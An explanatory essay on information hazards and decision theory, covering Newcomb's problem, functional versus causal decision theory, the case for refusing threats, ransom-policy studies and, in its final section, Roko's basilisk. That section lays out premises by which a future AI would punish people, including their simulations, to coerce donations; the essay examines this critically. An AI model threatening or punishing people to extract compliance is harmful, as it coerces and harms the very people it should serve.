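# Information hazards in decision theory: how sound ideas come to be misused by their readers

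## Information hazards and the decision theories behind them

An information hazard is a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information. A blackmail letter is a simple example. The blackmailer may have a damaging secret for years, but he can't use it to extort his victim until she knows he has it. His letter tells her what he has and what he wants for it. Everything in the letter is true, but she is worse off for having read it because he can now extort her.

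Decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, includes results about threats, predictions and exact copies of oneself. These results hold under stated conditions, and a reader who ignores the conditions can hurt herself or other people.

### What makes information hazardous

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may do harm or help someone to do harm. Most later writers use this definition. Bostrom leaves out false information because its dangers are mostly obvious. For example, people don't need a new concept to see why it is bad to tell someone that a carcinogenic drug is safe.

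Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as though it did not exist, since information usually brings large benefits and ignorance has dangers of its own. When the harm comes from knowing only part of something, the remedy may be to supply the rest. He also points out that secrecy policies have often served the people who ran them. The research group Convergence Analysis corrects some common misuses of the term. It notes that a hazard is a risk, so the harm may never occur, and that any harm may fall on people other than the one who learns the information. It also considers it unhelpful to call a whole field hazardous, such as all of biological research, without a specific reason to expect harm.

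Bostrom sorts information hazards both by how the information travels and by what damage it does. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough to create the risk, even without data or a blueprint. A well-prepared physicist who hears that a fission reaction could drive a bomb can work out the details herself. Decision theory spreads almost entirely as ideas of this kind, short enough to pass on in conversation. An attention hazard can arise even when the idea is already public. If defence experts keep discussing viral attacks, they show an attacker which of countless weapons to look into first. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, in his view a rather dull book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

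In a signaling hazard, the risk comes from what a statement reveals about the person who makes it. Working on a topic that attracts cranks can damage a serious researcher's reputation, and if the most capable people avoid the topic for that reason, it stays poorly understood. A template hazard comes from imitation. People copy the behavior of those around them, often without noticing, so a bad role model can do harm without arguing for anything.

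The category of information hazard closest to the misuse of decision theory is the ideological hazard, in which true information misleads someone because it combines with false beliefs or incomplete knowledge. Bostrom imagines a man called Bob, who believes that a certain scripture contains only literal truths and has resolved to do whatever it commands. Bob does not know that one verse commands people to drink sea water. If someone shows him the verse, he learns a true fact about what the scripture contains, and he drinks. The same can happen with a disputed theory of rational choice. Even if the theory is mistaken, it may be true that a certain act follows from it, and a reader who has resolved to live by the theory can come to harm by finding that out.

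Three other effects come up repeatedly. A commitment hazard arises when learning something weakens a person's ability to commit to a course of action. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver puts on a blindfold, he can no longer judge when to swerve, and his opponent, seeing this, has good reason to give way. The first driver would lose this advantage if he could see the road. A norm hazard arises when information changes what people expect of each other. Honest people do well where corruption is rare, but if they learn that it is common, they may decide that only fools follow the rules, and corruption then becomes more common still. A psychological reaction hazard harms people directly, through the distress of learning something. Bostrom describes a dying mother whose son has been killed in a distant war. If the letter with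 the news reaches her before she dies, she spends her last days in despair instead of dying in peace. Fear of Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who did not help to create it, is another example.

### Newcomb's problem

Much of this decision theory grew out of a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already guessed what she will do. If the predictor expected her to take only box B, that box holds $1,000,000. Otherwise, it is empty.

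Suppose that the 99% holds equally for both kinds of chooser. Their average winnings are then:

- Box B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act that causes the best expected results. Its followers accept these averages and still take both boxes. The million is already in box B or it is not, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Let *p* be the probability that the box is full. Taking box B alone brings *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both brings *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The second sum is $1,000 larger whatever the value of *p*. Philosophers say that taking both boxes dominates taking one.

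The two calculations differ only in the probability that box B is full. In the first, it is 99% for someone who takes one box and 1% for someone who takes both. In the second, it is *p* either way, because the choice has no effect on what the box contains.

Defenders of CDT accept that one-boxers end up richer, but they argue, as James Joyce did in 1999, that the predictor rewards irrational people. On this account, one-boxers nearly always face a full box and then give up a free $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reply in *Functional Decision Theory* that the predictor responds only to what she expects people to do, not to how they reason, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. The two camps disagree about whether getting richer in this way shows that the choice was rational.

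### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both end up poorer if both defect than if both cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent whose opponent is her perfect psychological twin. The twin sits in a separate room, and neither can communicate with the other. The agent's own winnings are as follows:

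| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Defecting brings $1,000 more in either column, so a follower of CDT defects. Her twin reasons the same way and defects too, and each leaves with $1,000.

But the twin reaches her conclusion by the same steps as the agent, so they will make the same choice. Either both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000. An agent who takes this into account cooperates purely out of self-interest, without trusting the twin. If her opponent were a stranger whose reasoning had no connection with hers, all four outcomes would be possible and she would do better to defect. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this game and Newcomb's problem have the same structure, with the twin in the predictor's place.

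### What the logical decision theories add

Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory (TDT, UDT and FDT), together called logical decision theories, extend the twin argument into a general rule. They all treat a decision as the output of a procedure that can run in several places, such as the agent's head, a copy of her, or a predictor's model of her. When she weighs an option, she should count what follows from it everywhere the procedure runs.

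Yudkowsky wrote up timeless decision theory (TDT) in 2010. A TDT agent chooses as if she were determining the output of the abstract computation she shares with her copies and predictors. Wei Dai had proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on the web forum Less Wrong in 2009. A UDT agent picks the best plan for responding to whatever she might observe, judged from her standpoint before she observed anything, and then keeps to it. Functional decision theory (FDT) came later and presents the common core of these theories to academic philosophers. An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result.

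All this depends on distinguishing two kinds of connection, which Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Whoever sees one result can infer the other, because both machines compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this connection subjunctive dependence. Suppose both calculators also happen to be pink. If one owner had bought a green model instead, the other calculator would still be pink. The shared colour is a coincidence, and no one should base a decision on it.

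The smoking lesion problem shows why this matters. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them fatal lung cancer 99% of the time. Evidential decision theory (EDT) says to choose the act one would be happiest to learn of, so an agent who follows it doesn't smoke, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. She gives up a pleasure without lowering her risk of cancer. Followers of CDT smoke, and so do followers of FDT, since the lesion does not carry out or predict anyone's reasoning. FDT therefore agrees with EDT on Newcomb's problem and with CDT on the smoking lesion.

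The line is harder to draw in cases that fall between the lesion and the predictor. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes a series of them, including a lesion that affects the rule by which a person decides and a Newcomb problem in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. It proposes that philosophers should look for the point in the series where they start to disagree with CDT, and argue about the simplest case beyond it.

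The case for taking one box requires a prediction that tracks the agent's own reasoning, and a good overall record doesn't establish that. With the sums above, taking one box wins on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, provided she is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. Many observers of human behaviour might be right that often overall without meeting this condition. For example, if 60% of people take one box, someone who predicts one box for everybody will be right 60% of the time. But she has no model of any individual, and the agent's choice makes no difference to what she put in the box.

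### Acts, policies and precommitment

An act is what an agent does on one occasion, while a policy is a rule that fixes in advance what she does in each situation. An agent who chooses the best act every time does not always follow the best policy. The standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the bargain but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Death would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000.

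Once the agent is safe in the city, paying looks like a pure loss, so followers of CDT and EDT would both keep the money. They know this about themselves in the desert, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. Paying does better if the agent compares whole policies before the driver decides. If the driver is wrong 1% of the time about both those who would pay and those who wouldn't, the policy of paying on arrival has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. The policy of keeping the money has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A follower of FDT therefore pays in the city, even though no one can make her.

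Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a policy directly and then takes the action it prescribes. They believe this makes a difference only in certain problems with several agents.

Thinking in policies can mean giving up money that the agent could certainly take, as in a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The agent sees a million dollars in box B, which the predictor put there only after predicting that, on seeing both boxes full, she would leave the $1,000 in the other box behind. An agent who follows FDT does leave it, although she knows for certain that she could take both. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that most people think it rational to take both boxes here, but they reply that the problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker problem, where many of the same people think it rational to pay.

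The philosopher Greene reaches one-boxing by a different argument. In an essay summarised in *Newcomb's Problem* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), he proposes ranking decision theories by how well they bring about what is valuable under idealised conditions. By this standard, the best disposition is to take only one box even when both are transparent, although as a single act, taking the extra $1,000 is plainly better than getting nothing. Much of the disagreement is about whether rationality is supposed to govern dispositions or acts.

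Precommitment is a step an agent takes to bind her later choice, such as signing an enforceable contract or putting on the blindfold in chicken. CDT often recommends it. A follower of CDT who hears of Newcomb's problem before the prediction would sign a contract to take only the opaque box, because signing would cause the predictor to fill that box. She would not sign a contract to give up smoking in the lesion problem, since that would do nothing for her health. A follower of FDT doesn't need a contract, because she already acts as she would have bound herself to act. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a large practical advantage, because binding oneself takes foresight and often money.

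Other people can inspect a contract, unlike a private resolution. The blindfold works on the second driver because he sees it, and the hitchhiker's resolve to pay saves her because this particular driver can read it. The case for refusing threats applies the same reasoning to blackmailers, so it also requires that the blackmailer can tell what the agent would do.

### How much of this is settled

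None of the logical decision theories is fully formalised. A follower of FDT has to ask what the world would be like if a fixed function gave a different output from its actual one, which is rather like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 came to 7000. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles and have no satisfactory account of how to reason with them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT, but they consider the obstacle technical, arguing that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions.

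A second gap matters more to anyone applying the theory to her own life. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out from evidence which things in the world depend on an agent's decision procedure. The author of a puzzle can stipulate that the twin reasons as the agent does. A person dealing with other people has to guess how closely their reasoning matches her own, with little help from the theory.

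Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT does better than its rivals is also narrower than it may sound, because it covers only "fair" problems. Informally, these are problems in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand, but they have no formal test for fairness. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) argues more broadly that writers in the field frequently declare one decision theory superior without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. Yudkowsky and Soares do name a measure, average utility, but a critic can still ask which problems belong in the average.

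Academic opinion leans the other way. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the 1,071 professional philosophers who answered favoured two boxes, 31% favoured one, and 31% gave some other answer. A further 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Specialists are much less divided: in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. That group has only 48 people, and they were asked about boxes rather than theories. Still, anyone who accepts FDT has to take one box, so none of the 73% can accept it, and the 21% must also include the adherents of EDT.

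## The argument for refusing threats and the conditions it needs

A threat is a declared intention to harm someone unless they comply, where carrying it out would also leave the threatener worse off. A blackmailer who publishes his victim's secret gets no money and may go to prison. He therefore has reason to threaten her only if she is likely to pay, which gives her a reason to be someone who refuses.

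Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it herself. She predicts the agent perfectly, and she runs the program only if she expects the agent to pay.

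An agent who follows CDT or EDT pays. Once the program is running, she must lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000, and the blackmailer predicted that she would reason this way. An agent who follows FDT compares policies instead. She would receive the letter and lose $1,000 if her policy were to pay, but the letter never comes if her policy is to refuse, so she refuses. Followers of CDT and EDT would also like to be people who refuse, and would even pay to bind themselves beforehand. The theories disagree only about what an agent should do if she has already received the letter and has not bound herself.

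The advice can change if the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is still less than paying $1,000. If she misjudges more than 0.1% of refusers, paying costs less, and a follower of FDT pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which the follower pays, but this looks like a slip for 0.11%.)

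### When refusing costs less than complying

The same comparison works for anyone who may face threats repeatedly. Suppose a person who always complies receives q_c threats a year, and complying with each one costs her c. Her yearly cost is q_c × c. If she always refuses, she receives q_r threats a year. The threateners carry out a share f of these, and each one they carry out does her harm D, so her yearly cost is q_r × f × D. Refusing is the better policy only if

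q_r × f × D < q_c × c

Suppose a person who complies with threats receives one every two years, and complying costs her $1,000 each time. If she refuses, threateners carry out half of their threats, and each one carried out does her $20,000 of harm. Each refused threat therefore costs her 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000 on average, ten times as much as complying. A policy of refusing costs her less overall only if it reduces the threats she receives to fewer than one every twenty years.

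| Policy and response | Threats per year | Share carried out | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.5 | none | $500 |
| Refuse, and threats fall tenfold | 0.05 | half | $500 |
| Refuse, and threats stay the same | 0.5 | half | $5,000 |
| Refuse, and threats stay the same | 0.5 | all | $10,000 |

The inequality also shows how accurately the threateners must predict whether she will pay. Suppose they threaten only the people they expect to pay, and they are right with probability *a* about payers and refusers alike. A payer then receives threats in proportion to *a*, and a refuser in proportion to 1 − *a*. Refusing is better only if *a* / (1 − *a*) is greater than (f × D) / c. In the example, (f × D) / c is 10, so the threateners have to be right more than 91% of the time. If they are right 60% of the time, refusing is better only when the average loss from a refused threat is less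 than 1.5 times the loss from complying.

Complying can also cost more than the sum demanded, because a blackmailer may take the money and publish anyway. If that happens after one payment in ten, the expected cost of each payment is $1,000 + 0.1 × $20,000 = $3,000. Complying then costs $1,500 a year, and refusing is cheaper if it brings threats below 0.15 a year. A blackmailer who comes back for more raises the cost of complying further. These reasons not to pay apply under any decision theory.

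These sums are averages over many years, so they suit a shopkeeper deciding whether to pay protection money better than they suit someone who may be killed the first time she refuses. If D is her life, hardly any reduction in the number of threats will be large enough to justify refusing.

### The four conditions

The rule "never give in to threats" leaves out what makes it work. It relies on four conditions:

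- The other party predicts or learns the agent's policy.
- The other party responds to the policy, by threatening refusers less often than payers.
- The other party loses something by carrying out the threat.
- The other party is making a threat at all.

If the other party can't tell people who refuse from people who give in, or threatens everyone regardless, q_r equals q_c and refusing deters nothing. If he gains from the harm itself, he has a reason to carry it out whether or not she gives in, and f is close to 1.

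An ordinary blackmailer comes closest to meeting all four conditions. He wants money, he chooses his victim, and publishing exposes him to arrest. A reputation for refusing can deter him, but a victim's private resolution to refuse probably won't, because he may be unable to see it. But if he is a former partner who wants to humiliate her, publishing is no loss to him, and her refusal gives him an excuse to do it.

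A kidnapper who deals with many families learns mainly from how most of them respond. If most pay, he keeps kidnapping, and one family's secret decision to refuse hardly changes how often he does it. That family bears nearly all the harm of refusing and receives a tiny part of the benefit. Killing a hostage may even help him, because it frightens the next family into paying. The calculation is different for a government that can commit a whole country to refusing.

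A follower of FDT might answer that the other families' decisions are linked to hers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten agents who will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten pay $1,000 to vote. If they have common knowledge that everyone follows CDT, nobody votes. A group of agents with common knowledge that everyone follows FDT does vote, because each member recognises that the others will reason as she does. Families of hostages, however, are strangers who decide in fear and on different grounds, so a family that refuses on principle can't assume that the others are doing the same.

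A police officer who tells a suspect to come quietly or face force makes what sounds like a threat. But she has come because of a warrant or a suspected crime, without considering whether he is likely to resist. Using force has drawbacks for the police, but they would lose more if suspects could escape arrest by struggling, so they nearly always follow through. Resisting leaves the suspect with injuries and further charges. The police have, in effect, adopted their own policy of not yielding. Other threateners can do the same, and if each side rushes to commit first, the result is a commitment race.

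A falling boulder meets none of the conditions. Nobody sent it, and its path doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so she should step aside.

### Where FDT gives no reason to refuse

An agent who follows FDT responds to the boulder as a follower of CDT would because, as with the smoking lesion, the danger doesn't depend on how she decides. The same holds for a threat that would have come anyway and a threatener who would act the same way whatever the agent's policy. Under FDT, she should then comply whenever complying is less bad for her than the harm it prevents.

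Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about unavoidable harm with a problem called Death in Damascus. Death has perfectly predicted where the agent will be tomorrow and will meet her there. She can stay in Damascus or spend $1,000 fleeing to Aleppo. Because Death will meet her in either city and FDT does not favour defiance for its own sake, a follower of the theory stays and keeps the $1,000.

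Sometimes FDT advises refusal for a simpler reason than deterrence. In a problem called XOR blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter only if she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or if she has termites and will not pay. A follower of EDT pays, because paying would be evidence that she has no termites. Followers of CDT and FDT both refuse, because the predictor has no power over the termites. He is not really threatening her, and paying him would not change whether she has them.

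It can be hard to know whether a prediction depends on the agent's reasoning in the way FDT requires. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that a predictor may use only a crude statistic. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor might know only where someone comes from. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and gives the same advice as CDT. A kidnapper who guesses from a passport whether a ransom will arrive is a similar predictor. If his guess would be the same whatever this hostage's family decided, FDT gives them no reason to refuse him.

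MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign where the ordinary one shows a minus. The two machines do the same sum if the minus sign means "positive" in that country, and different sums if it has its usual meaning. The foreign calculator is physically the same in both cases, and only our interpretation of it differs. He thinks the same is true of an agent and someone who predicts her, so there may be no definite answer about what FDT recommends. Defenders of FDT would need an account of when two processes run the same computation, and he thinks most existing accounts allow one physical process to run very many computations at once.

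### What ransom policies have achieved

Governments that refuse to pay ransoms provide some evidence of how much refusal deters kidnappers. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, sorted countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and used a statistical model to find when the rate of kidnapping changed. They estimate that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013.

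This supports the claim that kidnappers respond to incentives, but the effect is much smaller than the tenfold reduction in the worked example. Suppose, as a rough reading, that a country that concedes suffers 87% more kidnappings than it would if it refused. Refusing then does less harm overall only if refusing a demand does, on average, less than 1.87 times as much harm as meeting it. This condition is hard to meet when refusal leads to a death. It is easier to meet if the harm of paying includes the further attacks that the ransom will finance.

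Mellon, Bergen and Sterman (2017) took a less favourable view of refusal in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a report for the think tank New America. They compiled cases of Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001, and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. But among hostages held by jihadist groups, 81% of those from the European Union went free, compared with 25% of Americans, whose government refuses concessions.

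Ransom policy probably doesn't explain that whole gap. Some groups killed Americans for publicity or to punish American foreign policy, and might have done so even if the US government had been willing to pay. The two studies also disagree about how many kidnappings a refusal prevents, which is the quantity that matters most to the argument. If kidnappers seize whichever foreigner is within reach, they can't target citizens of countries that pay.

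Neither study describes a person to whom both sides of the inequality apply. When a government refuses, the hostage suffers the harm and future travellers get the benefit of any deterrence. Refusing may be defensible as public policy, but it isn't the self-interested bargain that decision theorists have in mind.

### Schwarz's objection

Even where all four conditions hold, philosophers dispute whether it is rational to refuse a threat that has already been made. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz published the criticisms he had made as a referee of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. In one of his examples, a woman can pay a blackmailer $1, once, to keep secret an indiscretion that would ruin her. Under FDT, she should not pay, because the blackmailer probably wouldn't have threatened her if she were the kind of person who doesn't pay. Schwarz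 thinks she would be insane not to pay, since she has already been blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it.

He also stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even a committed refuser may be blackmailed. The victim is rationally certain that she will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't protect her by deterring other blackmailers. These stipulations remove the usual practical reasons for refusing and leave only the one peculiar to FDT.

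Schwarz concedes that this is a weak objection on its own, since neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. So he turns to the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who have already received the letter, CDT agents do far better, because they lose $1 while FDT agents lose everything. FDT looks better only if the comparison also includes people who never received a letter because the blackmailer expected them to refuse.

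A reader replied to the post that the damaging cases are either impossible or rare. If the blackmailer is infallible, he never threatens a follower of FDT, so it makes no sense to ask how badly she does when threatened. If he sometimes makes mistakes, she does occasionally suffer, but less often than she benefits. Schwarz answered that he had meant the fallible version. He agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better than selfish followers of CDT on average across a population. But he denied that this average is the right test, and suggested comparing the theories over a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. He thinks CDT generally does better on that test, though he accepted that he could not prove it was the better one to use.

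The reply is strong against the claim that followers of FDT end up poorer overall, but weaker in the case of the woman with the letter, who already knows she is one of the rare cases. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence. Their agent refuses even when she knows the blackmailer has made a mistake about her, because she judges her choice by how that way of choosing turns out in general.

FDT may not even do better on average in every case. Schwarz describes a man who is certain that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant staying childless, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist in misery than not at all, so under FDT he should have children. A follower of CDT in his position stays childless and has a much better life.

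Schwarz also suggests deterring blackmailers by changing what the agent cares about. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin for both parties over paying has a good reason to refuse under CDT. Blackmailers who know her character will avoid her just as they avoid a follower of FDT. This may also describe real deterrence better, since acquaintances can often tell that a person is proud or vindictive, but hardly anyone could tell that she accepts a particular theory of counterfactuals.

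### The Bomb case

MacAskill designed a harsher test, in which FDT advises an agent to burn to death to save $100. The agent must take one of two boxes and can see inside both. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. A predictor that died long ago put the bomb there because it expected her to choose the right-hand box. If it had expected her to choose the left-hand box, it would have put no bomb there. The predictor makes one error in a trillion trillion predictions. Nobody else remains in the universe, so the agent's choice can't affect anyone's future behaviour.

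An agent following CDT or EDT pays the $100, while one following FDT takes the bomb. A policy of going left, even at the sight of a bomb, does her no harm unless the predictor makes a mistake, which almost never happens, whereas a policy of going right costs her $100 nearly every time. Going left therefore has the better average outcome unless she values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars, which is $100 divided by the predictor's error rate of one in a trillion trillion.

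The case breaks a principle that MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which he considers a basic requirement on any decision theory. An agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each option will bring should choose the option that is best for her. Opponents can reply that following the principle also has bad results. If Parfit's hitchhiker follows it, she will keep her money once she is in the city, which is why the driver leaves her in the desert.

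Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, defended the verdict in a reply published beneath the critique. He holds that a decision problem should always include a well-specified account of how agents get into it. The description of Bomb includes an error rate, so it also covers all the other cases, in which the predictor was right and the box was empty. Demski wants to judge the agent's policy across all the cases, using the probabilities that held before she saw anything. By this standard, going left is the best policy, and the agent who burns was extremely unlucky in following it.

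MacAskill had already objected to judging choices by earlier probabilities. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. Her earlier expectations favour avocado, but she should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that a policy can take new information into account. Even by her earlier expectations, the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer. Using new information and following the best policy usually lead to the same act. The only exceptions are problems such as Bomb, where somebody has predicted how the agent will respond to the information.

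Another commenter noticed that the original wording doesn't specify what the predictor's simulation of the agent saw. If the simulated agent saw an empty left-hand box, she took it. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and even under UDT she should take the right-hand box. The objection works only if the predictor was predicting what she would do on seeing the bomb.

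*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by appealing to subjunctive dependence. It argues that anyone who grants such a link between the agent and the predictor must accept one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. But a critic can grant the link and still think it stops mattering once the agent can see what is in the box.

In practice, how rarely a case like Bomb would arise matters more than which choice is right in it. A real person who found such a note would have much better reason to doubt it than to believe the predictor had made a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error. The thought experiment rules out this doubt by stipulation. Someone who applies it to her own life has to assume the predictor's accuracy herself, and that assumption makes the ruinous act look like a good policy.

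### Commitments and metaphysics

The dispute narrows if the theory is advice about what sort of agent to become. MacAskill prefers a view he calls global CDT, which uses CDT to assess characters and rules as well as acts. On this view, paying a blackmailer can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who refuses. He thinks this captures most of what attracts people to FDT. Global CDT also makes the best disposition depend on the agent's world, including who can read her character and how they will react.

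*Decision theory and metaphysics* (2026), a series of essays, reaches a similar position, though its writer is sympathetic to the logical decision theories. It argues that their practical recommendations follow more naturally from an uncontroversial framework called commitment theory. People agree that binding oneself in advance to refuse a predictor's blackmail can be worthwhile. One can therefore make a general commitment now to act in future as if one had already made whatever specific commitments would have been best. An agent who manages this will refuse the blackmailer without having to believe that refusing is rational at that moment.

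On this reading, much of the advice holds, but only if the commitment exists before the blackmailer decides whom to threaten. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), from the same series, describes a victim who never made one. A near-perfect predictor demands $100 to keep her embarrassing secret, which he would not have done if he had expected her to refuse. She had never considered how to respond to blackmail until his demand arrived. An AI system that faces blackmail as soon as it exists, before it can modify itself, would be in the same position. Refusers are richer on average, which is a reason to have become one earlier, but the essay argues that this gives neither the victim nor the AI system a clear reason to refuse now.

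According to the essay, three claims could give the victim a reason to refuse. The first is that there may be other branches of reality, and refusing in this one spares her blackmail in those. The second is that refusing may change the past or make her present situation impossible, so that something else happened instead. The third is that she may be an abstract computation rather than a person in the physical world, and the computation's output determines whether the blackmail ever takes place. All three are claims about what exists, and most people would not accept them without argument.

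Yudkowsky and Soares deny that FDT needs anything of the kind. They argue that a follower of CDT in a deterministic world also imagines doing things she cannot do, so followers of both theories rely on imagined alternatives and neither is more deluded than the other. The essay on metaphysics replies that other theories have the agent imagine acting differently in the situation she is in, while only FDT has her imagine that her choice could make that situation impossible.

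A defender might say instead that the victim could be a model inside the predictor's mind, in which case her refusal would prevent the real threat. That is a sensible argument if the predictor simulates her in full detail. But FDT can also recommend refusing a predictor who makes rough guesses and is right only 60% of the time, provided the harm is small enough. The essay argues that for the defence to work in that case, she would have to be completely undecided about whether she is having the experiences she is having, a degree of scepticism that few people would accept.

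Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, commented that his first post on it was open about such assumptions. The post described the decision maker as a program that cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures, which might all exist. He added that this picture is harder to apply to uncertainty about logic or mathematics. One can believe that every possible world exists, but it seems to make no sense to believe that impossible ones do.

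The essay accepts something close to these claims and so favours refusing. A reader who rejects them can still commit herself in advance to refusing and let potential blackmailers know it. If she made no such commitment before the threat arrived, she has only ordinary reasons to refuse, such as her reputation, the risk that the blackmailer will come back for more, or concern for his next victim.

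## Roko's basilisk and the objections to it

In July 2010, a Less Wrong user called Roko described a blackmailer who, unlike those in the earlier cases, does not yet exist when the victim makes her choice. He suggested that a powerful, well-meaning future AI might punish people who had known about the dangers facing humanity and had not given everything they could to avert them. The punishment was supposed to influence people who foresaw it, so merely reading the argument seemed to put someone at risk. Other users named the argument Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance.

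The basilisk is the best-known example of acausal blackmail, a supposed threat that works without contact because the victim predicts what the threatener would do.

### A threat from the future

Suppose Alice has the source code for Bob, a computer program that will start running only after she has died or forgotten about him. She is certain that someone will run it. She can see from the code that Bob will do things she likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Bob never contacts her, but she seems to have good reason to pay.

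Whether Bob's code could contain such a plan depends on how he makes decisions. If he follows CDT, he will notice that Alice has already either paid or not paid, and that hurting her now can't change that. Alice can predict this reasoning, so she ignores him. If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he takes into account that Alice predicted his choice by running his decision procedure in her head. He can therefore count her payment as one result of being someone who punishes.

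Suppose the money is worth G to Bob, and punishing Alice costs him K. Let p₁ be the chance that she pays if he is someone who punishes, and p₀ the chance that she pays if he isn't. On average, a policy of punishing her for not paying gains him

(p₁ − p₀) × G − (1 − p₁) × K

If the money is worth $1,000 to him and punishing her costs him $100, the results are as follows:

| Alice | Pays if Bob would punish | Pays if he wouldn't | Bob's average gain from punishing |
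|---|---|---|---|
| Can read his code and gives in | 100% | 0% | $1,000 |
| Can't read his code, but pays half the time out of fear | 50% | 50% | −$50 |
| Can read his code and never gives in | 0% | 0% | −$100 |

Bob gains from being willing to punish Alice only if she can read his code and gives in. If she can't read it and pays out of fear, he would have got just as much money had he been harmless. Punishing her when she doesn't pay is a waste.

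### What Roko was arguing for

Roko applied this reasoning to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a goal that Yudkowsky, the founder of Less Wrong, had proposed for a future AI. An AI with this goal would act on the values that humanity would reach with more knowledge and reflection. Roko's post was dense, and he continued the argument in the comments beneath it. Spelled out, it has seven premises:

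1. People will one day build a superintelligent AI that pursues CEV.
2. This AI will wish it had existed sooner, because it could have saved people who died, and it will accept harming a few people to save many.
3. It will be able to punish those who gave too little, if necessary by simulating them after their deaths, and they care now about what happens to the simulations.
4. Some people today can predict the AI so well that their choices depend on what it will really do.
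5. If these people foresee a punishment, they will give more.
6. No other possible agent gives them an equally strong reason to do the opposite.
7. The AI will therefore adopt a policy of punishing those who gave too little, and will keep to it although their choices are already in the past.

RationalWiki, a website critical of Less Wrong, quotes the post's central paragraph in its article *Roko's basilisk*. Roko expected the punishment to fall on people who knew about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or its future) but did not give all their disposable income to reduce them. People who ignored the subject would enjoy the new world, while perhaps the less generous half of the donors suffered. He thought donors who worried about being punished would be even more likely to be targeted. He called this unjust, but said utilitarians accept this kind of injustice.

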